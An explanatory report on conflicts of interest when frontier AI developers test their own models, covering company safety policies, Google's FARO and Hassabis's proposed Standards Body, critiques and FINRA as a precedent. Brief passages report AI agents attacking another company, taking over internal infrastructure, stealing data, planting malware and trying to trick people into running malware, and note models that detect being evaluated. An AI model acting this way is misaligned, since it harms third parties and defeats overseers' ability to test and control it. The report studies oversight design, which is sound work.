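# Industry-Run Safety Evaluation of Frontier AI and Its Conflicts of Interest

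## Who tests frontier AI and what can bias the result

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some test everyday reliability, while others test for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, attacks on computer networks, or a model that acts against the wishes of the people operating it.

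The developer also usually decides what the results mean. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They inform the board afterwards, and need its approval in advance only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other firms' models already pose similar risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks.

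In 2026 the largest developers proposed to set the common tests as well. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body that grew out of that idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They planned to start it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez also has a stake in who writes the guardrails.

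### Five jobs that share one word

People use "evaluation" for at least five different jobs, and different bodies can do them. A test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon involves all five:

- Writing the standard. A standard is an agreed rule saying what must be tested, how, and what counts as passing. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. A full standard would also fix how much help is significant and how to measure it.
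- Running the test. A tester might give one group of biology graduates the model and another group only a search engine, set both the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, and compare how far they get.
- Auditing the developer. An audit is a check by someone other than the developer that its safety claims are true and that it followed its stated procedures. The auditor would ask whether the company tested the same version it released, and whether the filters meant to block weapons questions were really running.
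- Certifying the auditors. Somebody has to decide who is competent and independent enough to do that checking. In California a state agency will do so under a law of September 2026.
- Enforcing the result. If the model fails, somebody has to hold it back, restrict it or impose a penalty. Under the two company policies above, that somebody is the company's own leadership.

Keeping the jobs apart matters because bias can enter at any of them. Whoever writes the standard can determine the outcome by moving the pass mark, without changing any test results. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic published the change with its reasons, which are respectable because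 the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. Still, Anthropic defined the threshold and would also have to act if it were crossed.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose giving several of these jobs to separate bodies. They argue that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff or methods, and that the body that certifies evaluators should not run evaluations itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of a model in isolation cannot establish that its developer is safe. A model may pass every test, but harm could still follow if thieves steal it or the company uses a riskier version internally. Saying that a model passed its tests is therefore different from saying that its developer passed an audit.

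### Conflict of interest without dishonesty

A person or organization has a conflict of interest when it has a private reason to reach a judgment other than the one its duty requires. The conflict exists whether or not it affects the judgment. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's lawsuit even if the judge would have ruled correctly. Judges therefore step aside in such cases, and people don't treat this as an admission of wrongdoing.

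Developers that test their own systems have what Brundage and colleagues call a "structural conflict of interest". They compete on capability, speed and market share while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and their safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on experts in general that found bias can shape what they notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, "even without conscious intent". Forensic science built safeguards against such bias because skill and good faith did not protect its examiners.

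The effect should be larger in tests that require more judgment, and frontier testing requires a lot. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it also told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

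A developer can find an unwelcome result in its own tests, publish it and act on it to its own disadvantage. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, according to a news article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. At that level a model could attack well-defended computer systems without step-by-step instructions. TechSpot reported that OpenAI then slowed the release. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because they see the results that a company announces but have no count of the borderline ones that it resolved in its own favour. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that month, because its agents had recently attacked another company, Hugging Face.

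A related problem is capture, the process by which a regulator or standards body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Unlike a conflict of interest, which can exist on a body's first day, capture may take years and may happen to a body that began with no conflict. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a form that looks mild, in which evaluators are formally separate from developers but have absorbed their questions, methods and idea of what counts as a risk.

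### Why a developer might want a lenient test, or a strict one

Revenue is the plainest reason for a company to test its own models leniently. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its income, and that continuous, overlapping releases are "inherent" to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026), who reviewed the prospectus for Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. On that account, a test that delays a model by two months costs the company revenue, while one that clears it for release costs nothing that quarter.

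Competition adds to the pressure not to delay a release. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. The argument is persuasive for any single company, but every company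 can make it at once by pointing to the others. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation the argument describes had not yet arisen.

Liability gives a company reasons both for and against making its tests easy to pass. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A passed test helps a company show in court that it took reasonable care, while a failed one helps the other side, so the company has a reason to prefer an easy test. But a court or an insurer that learns how easy the test was will give it little weight, and an easy test does nothing to prevent the harm that leads to the lawsuit.

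But developers also need people to trust their products. Lehane argues that technical leadership will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy systems, though it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. Brundage and colleagues describe how strict testing could make care a commercial advantage. Buyers cannot see how safe a model is, so a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. A credible audit lets the careful developer prove the difference to government buyers, large companies and insurers, but only if the careless developer would fail it.

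Developers also have reason to fear each other's mistakes. A serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", Anthropic said in its filing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some people inside these companies also believe that the technology could kill everyone, including them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Wang and Soni reported. Someone who believes that has a strong personal reason to want a hard test.

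These motives can coexist because they apply to different tests. Most of the reasons for strictness concern a test that every company has to take, while the reasons for leniency are strongest when a company is testing its own model in the week before launch. The same executives may therefore campaign sincerely for tough common rules and still interpret a borderline result generously when it concerns their own model.

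Large developers might also favour strict requirements out of self-interest, if they can meet them cheaply and smaller competitors cannot. This is roughly what Gomez alleges. Lehane answers that the rules should bind only the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. That would spare most small firms, but it leaves open how a company growing towards the frontier would fare under rules its larger rivals had written.

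### Independence has parts

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is an independent evaluator. A fully independent evaluator does not depend on the company it audits for funding, appointment, access to evidence, permission to publish or staff, but an evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not others.

Payment can bias an evaluator even without bribery. Brundage and colleagues say that an evaluator's fee should not depend on its findings, but that this is not enough because the evaluator may still hope for repeat work. Other professions treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a firm specializing in auditing them would struggle to stay below that threshold. A developer that picks its own auditor can also look for a friendly one, even if someone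 else pays.

Evaluators need enough access to find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the evaluator finds something worrying. Evaluators may also be unable to report their findings, including bad news, without the company's permission. Personal conflicts of interest can come from shares, friendships, past jobs and hoped-for future ones. Brundage and colleagues list safeguards that include waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Because many of the best experts own shares in the companies concerned, Brundage and colleagues accept a compromise in which the lead auditor should hold no direct stake and other team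 members should disclose theirs.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports make them independent in some respects but not others. The reviewing organisation and the individual reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must also have no close personal ties there. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These terms on personnel and publication are strong, but Anthropic selects the reviewer, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The policy also doesn't require the company to follow the reviewer's advice.

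In 2025, several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Researchers from Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and were co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models. It adds that an evaluator may be free to publish but rely on computers, funds or model access that others can withdraw, or may have ample resources but face limits on what it can report.

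Even a fully independent tester could get a wrong result. Anthropic told investors that its models may be aware they are being evaluated, which limits what its tests can establish. An outside tester would face the same problem.

### Five questions for any arrangement

For any scheme of testing, five questions locate most of the places where a private interest could bend the outcome:

- Who writes the test? This includes who may later change the pass mark.
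- Who pays, and can the payer stop paying after a bad result?
- Who picks the evaluator?
- Who may publish the findings, and does anyone hold a veto?
- Who can delay a release?

The answers to the five questions need not all be the same party. A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs the clinical trials and pays fees that fund the government's review of them, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug is safe enough to sell. When a frontier developer tests its own model under its own policy, the developer is the answer to all five questions.

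## Google's proposal for an industry-funded testing body under federal oversight

Google has proposed moving some of these decisions from the developer to a private body that would be funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. There are two versions of the proposal. Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June, describes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. Hassabis's personal essay of 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for a "Standards Body" that could eventually keep a model off the American market.

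Both versions are modelled on the self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry's members, usually with the industry's funding and sometimes under a government agency. Both cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fullest argument for copying FINRA is in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), an April article by a Harvard law student, which Google links to in its paper.

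### How a model would go through the Standards Body

Under Hassabis's scheme, only sufficiently powerful models would need testing. The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Less capable models, for example from startups or universities, would be exempt. Hassabis does not specify whether the developer or the body would run the benchmarks used to classify a model.

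A Frontier Lab would then share the model for review "up to 30 days" before release. That wording sets only a maximum, so a lab that shared its model three days before launch would still be taking part. Testers would measure whether the model could help with hacking, biological attacks or other severe harms. In models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, they would look for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would join tests involving national security.

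Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis writes that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and does not say who would decide that the procedure was ready.

The body would write its early tests in consultation with the labs and might update them every quarter. Later it would write held-out tests, whose questions developers never see. Otherwise a developer could train a model, on purpose or not, on material that resembles the questions, and a good score would show only that the model had been trained for the test. An evaluator can test a company's model without showing the company the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles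 Brundage, ran with Google. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of the pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis does not say what would trigger this. The labs would need legal protection, because competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes that Congress write an antitrust exception for safety coordination.

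Industry would probably provide most of the money, which has to be enough to hire leading specialists and pay for the computing for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added that independent members would form the majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

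### The white paper's lighter procedure

Google asks less of developers in its white paper. A company would join FARO once it had developed a frontier model, initially defined as one trained with about 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Google concedes that this count is a poor guide to danger and wants to replace it promptly with a measure of abilities. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would formally attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Because the attestation is the company's own statement, FARO would not have to test the model. Separately, the company would give the government early access to models that went beyond existing ones in areas sensitive for national security.

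An independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, the technical summaries that developers publish with a model. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Google wants these limits to keep audits consistent and to protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. But an auditor who sees only documents chosen in advance may be unable to check whether the company released the version of the model it tested.

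Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) and called the audits "voluntary". Google expects audits of the models themselves to come later, after FARO has adopted technical standards.

### Who appoints the board, and who can fail a model

Neither Google nor Hassabis says who would appoint the board. An "independent" director chosen by the companies has a reason to keep them happy. Thomas suggests requiring candidates for independent seats to win a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. This should produce directors the industry respects, but it also lets the companies block anyone they expect to be strict.

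Hassabis would require models to pass the body's tests, but he also doesn't say whether the staff, the board or the supervising agency decides if a model passes, whether a developer can appeal, or what happens if a developer releases a model that failed. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of these proposals and proposes a process for it. Examiners on the body's staff would raise a violation and try to settle it with the developer. A developer that still disagreed could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court.

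The choice of supervising agency is also open, though Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department, among others. The SEC has long supervised such bodies, but Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would be open to political pressure. He therefore insists that independence should come from the board, not the agency.

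Both versions tie the checks to a model's release, but a model can do harm before then. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that several weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over some of its internal infrastructure, but continued training and evaluating them. A review in the last month before release would have come too late. Thomas would also require models for internal use to pass safety tests.

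### Four premises for industry money and staff

Thomas argues that much of what a tester needs to know about a frontier model is a trade secret or exists only in the experience of the people who built it. The developers also own much of the computing power that large tests need. But they have not always known what their own models were doing. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) pointed to two disclosed incidents that nobody detected at the time, one in which models stole data and one in which they planted malware.

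Expertise also exists outside the companies. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that during a test Claude Mythos 5 had tried to trick real people into running malware, with a severity the institute had not anticipated. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a rival plan from June 2026, would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Thomas agrees that CAISI has the core expertise to build around. Outsiders also make mistakes. Transformer reported that a Meta model hacked another company during a test because an outside evaluator had set up the test environment wrongly. These cases are a good argument for giving testers access to company engineers and computers, perhaps by lending staff to technical committees, but a much weaker argument for giving the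 companies a vote on the pass mark.

The argument from speed is that AI models change too quickly for conventional regulation to keep up. Thomas writes that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, whereas FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect on publication, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. City Journal quotes a similar argument from a paper by Gavoor, that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Legislatures have still acted, and OpenAI lists frontier AI measures in California, New York and Illinois. But MINT Research notes that the Illinois audit requirement, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect only in January 2028, and developers will release several generations of models in between.

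A law can let an expert body set the details of testing and revise them quickly, whoever funds it. Thomas considers legislation essential to make membership in Google's proposed body compulsory and its rules binding, so a slow Congress would delay the plan along with everyone else's.

Public pay scales are a harder problem to solve. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker also defended industry funding on the ground that it would allow the body to hire computer scientists at market rates. Thomas concedes that Congress could in principle charge developers a compulsory fee and use it to pay government testers just as well, but answers that Congress has never given a direct regulator such freedom, while it has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organisations.

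That argument rests on political habit, and recent events support it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could offer better pay and perhaps steadier employment, but it would recruit from the same small group of people and face the same conflicts of interest.

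The best of the four premises is that rivals need a common rule, because a developer that delays a release alone falls behind its competitors. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting its safety testing time. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but only if it bound every developer, and Hassabis would make it voluntary at first. The rule would work equally well if a government agency set it, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes.

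### The reception in July 2026

Rivals praised the essay within days. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Hassabis had prepared for its release by briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials for months, according to Axios. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) attributed the warm reception partly to Hassabis himself, a Nobel laureate based in London who had largely stayed out of Silicon Valley's feuds.

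The companies also had a recent reason to want predictable rules. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

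Supporters gave different reasons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark as saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the tests to develop standards for policy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Kahn reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and generally an opponent of tech regulation, preferred the idea to having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

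Marcus, a long-time critic of the industry, also backed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, provided that the testing was transparent and independent. He recalled having asked the Senate for such testing in 2023. Sacks liked the plan because it limited the government's involvement, while Marcus liked it because it might lead to tests that companies could not refuse, and one body would probably struggle to satisfy both.

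A commenter on Marcus's post argued that if testers publish their procedure in advance, developers can train models to recognise the test and behave well in it, much as Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. But outsiders cannot check that a secret procedure is fair. Testers could address both problems by publishing the rules, the pass mark and the results while keeping the questions secret, but neither Google nor Hassabis commits to publishing the results.

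The White House was also interested. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan with the SEC as supervisor. The Information wrote of the praise that "those accolades won't get us far".

### From voluntary to mandatory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary participation. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory testing, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards, Kahn reported. Without a roadmap, the voluntary stage may never end, because the companies subject to a mandatory test could always argue that it needed more work.

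In Hassabis's defence, it makes sense to try the test out before it becomes binding, because a bad test with the force of law could block harmless models and clear dangerous ones. A law could meet both concerns by setting the date when the test becomes binding and letting the supervising agency postpone it only if it publishes its reasons. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the government could buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards. He thinks the president could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

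Other critics reject the whole approach. Kahn quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who said that "self-regulation is not viable", and the independent analyst Carmi Levy, who called the essay a "self-serving roadmap". Thomas agrees that companies cannot regulate themselves, but argues that they can regulate each other if membership is compulsory and an agency can overrule them. Each developer wants its rivals inspected. The body would also have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000, so the public could watch each one closely.

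Rivalry among the companies is a safeguard only where their interests differ, and a dozen developers might well agree on a low pass mark or a short review. In that case only the independent directors and the supervising agency would have a reason to object. Critics accuse FINRA of similar leniency towards the large brokerages that fund it.

Thomas sees little risk that costly rules would protect the largest developers from smaller rivals, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, far more than compliance would. This argument fits a threshold based on computing power better than one based on capability, which is what Google and Hassabis ultimately want. Walker observed in the interview with Frazier that smaller models are increasingly capable. A capability threshold would cover a company that had built a dangerous model cheaply, and the cost of testing could be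 a serious burden for that company.

In its white paper, Google proposes that FARO's board balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) warns that this phrase can turn a company's release schedule into part of the national interest, so that a regulator who waits for more evidence seems to be harming the country. Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, proposes giving public-interest members a majority on the board, making the funding compulsory and independently administered, publishing audit summaries, and limiting staff movement between the regulator and the companies.

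### Five open questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

The most detailed critique came from people who think a body modelled on FINRA could work. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy identified five unresolved questions. Vinh Nguyen was previously chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

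Their first concern is independence. They think the closest parallel to companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing bonds paid for the ratings. A majority of public members on the board helps, but those members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. A related concern is access, which developers now grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Even an evaluator that is free to reach its own conclusions may therefore see only what a company chooses to show. Testing talent has also moved increasingly into the private sector.

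National security raises problems that FINRA never had. A finding that a model can break into a certain kind of system is useful to an attacker, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a highly valuable target for spies. The body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies if they take too much control of it. But if they are too little involved, testers might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary.

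Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies would accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. Gondwe objects that countries with little say in the tests would be exposed to whatever the tests miss, such as failures in local languages.

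Measurement is perhaps the hardest of the five. Benchmarks stop being informative once the best models all score near the top, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

### Separating the money from the test

The authors' main remedy is to split the work into three parts from the outset, with separate organisations and separate money:

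- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for these.
- Shared infrastructure, meaning the tools and systems that every evaluator uses to run tests. The developers would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which builds benchmarks for AI.
- The evaluations themselves. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry these out, for example RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, together with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

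For biological weapons, neutral funders would pay the people who decide how much help from a model is too much. AI companies would pay for the secure computers and software used in the test, and RAND or a similar body would run it and report the result. A developer could then slow testing by cutting its funding, but it could not use that funding to loosen the limit on how much help is acceptable.

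Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that commit each developer to provide funding and access to its models, including unreleased internal ones, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The proposal would set up three levels of disclosure from the start: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities for the government. A small group with security clearances would tell evaluators which threats to look for but would not write the tests. Scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules would make evaluation a profession in its own right rather than a step toward a job at a developer. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

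They would also certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model on a single day. This is closer to the annual audits in Google's white paper than to Hassabis's pre-release test, although their evaluators would see far more than a predefined set of documents.

The separation would remove the most direct conflict of interest, a developer paying the people who decide what counts as passing, but the industry would keep some influence. Specification writers would still depend on company engineers to explain how the newest models work, and whoever builds the testing tools affects what evaluators can measure easily. The institutions in the third group would also have to learn on the job because, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet done frontier evaluation at scale. Contracts bind only the developers that sign them, so unless a law required participation,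 the developer with the most to hide could stay out. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say who would stop a model that failed.

### Where neutral money could come from

Nguyen and colleagues insist on "no dollar generated by an AI company" but name no source of neutral money. Such money is scarce even among the institutions that debate the question. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a Brookings commentary, urges governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards only with enforcement and a role for civil society. Its disclosure lists Google and Meta as general donors to Brookings, where Tabassi directs the AI initiative. The donations do not show that anyone's judgment has suffered, but a strict rule about the origin of money could exclude many of the people qualified to write the specifications.

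A neutral funder of the testing body would at least have to raise less money than FINRA does. Fifty specialists at Thomas's figure of $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, whereas FINRA's budget, paid by industry fees, is $1.3 billion. Congress could afford the specialists, but an annual appropriation is open to political pressure, and the government has its own interest in the results because it buys AI and competes with China.

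Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, and these companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution, and foreign models running on American computers would contribute too. Taken literally, the council authors' test would rule out this levy because much of the money would come from AI companies, but it would also rule out ordinary taxes on those companies. Independence depends more on whether the payer can reduce or redirect the money after a bad result, and a levy fixed by law would prevent that. However, the levy would need an act of Congress, and Google, which both sells computing power and develops models, would be among the companies collecting it.

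## FINRA and INPO, two industry-funded regulators in finance and nuclear power

FINRA, the model for both Google's and Hassabis's proposals, grew out of an association that brokers founded in 1939. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electric utilities set up in 1979, does a comparable job for nuclear power stations. Each gets its funding from the companies it inspects. FINRA publishes its penalties and can put a firm out of business, while INPO keeps its grades secret and relies mostly on peer pressure among chief executives.

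### How FINRA regulates brokers

In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the new SEC ready to step in if needed, and the Maloney Act later extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it, according to an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties. Membership did not become generally compulsory until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

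FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms and 634,000 people who work for them, Smith (2026) told the House of Representatives in testimony for FINRA. It conducts thousands of examinations a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas writes that a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member of the industry, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one.

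FINRA's case against Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, shows how it disciplines a member. In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint alleging that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and misused customers' assets. A FINRA hearing panel ruled against the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million. FINRA's internal appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council, upheld part of the findings and expelled Alpine, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Firms can then appeal to the SEC, where Alpine Securities (2025) filed its brief six years after the complaint. A firm that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.

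The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA. It inspected FINRA's programmes 21 times in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO concluded that the SEC was meeting its goals for this work. The public cannot easily judge for itself, because the SEC refused to disclose exactly what it had made FINRA change and why, according to Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again*.

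### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the following totals. Disgorgement is profit a wrongdoer has to give up, and restitution is money returned to customers.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
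| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

Over the five years, FINRA barred 1,102 people from the industry but expelled only 19 firms. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) found that in disciplinary cases FINRA concentrated its bars on overt dishonesty and harm to investors. A broker who steals from clients therefore runs a real risk of losing the right to work, while a firm faces a much smaller risk of being expelled.

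The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, but total sanctions rose by 77% to $154 million, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. Most of the increase was disgorgement, which must have grown from about $5 million to more than $60 million, based on the law firm's figures. Fines also rose, but they would have fallen by 15% without a single $26 million penalty, according to Quest CE's *FINRA Enforcement Trends Shift in 2025 Sanctions Study*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that restitution fell by 35% to about $15 million.

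Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or a weaker regulator. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* mentions a strong stock market, which leads to fewer complaints, and a decline in the number of firms. Brian Rubin of Eversheds Sutherland also saw a shift towards fixing problems instead of punishing them, at least in milder cases. In 2025 FINRA also offered its staff a voluntary buyout and merged its enforcement, supervision and market-oversight functions, according to its annual report (FINRA, 2026).

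FINRA's critics think it was too lenient long before that. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors, Kahn reported. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to pay for proper compliance. FINRA fined UBS Financial $20 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*. By Bennett's reasoning, a fine of that size deters a firm only if it exceeds what the missing controls would have cost.

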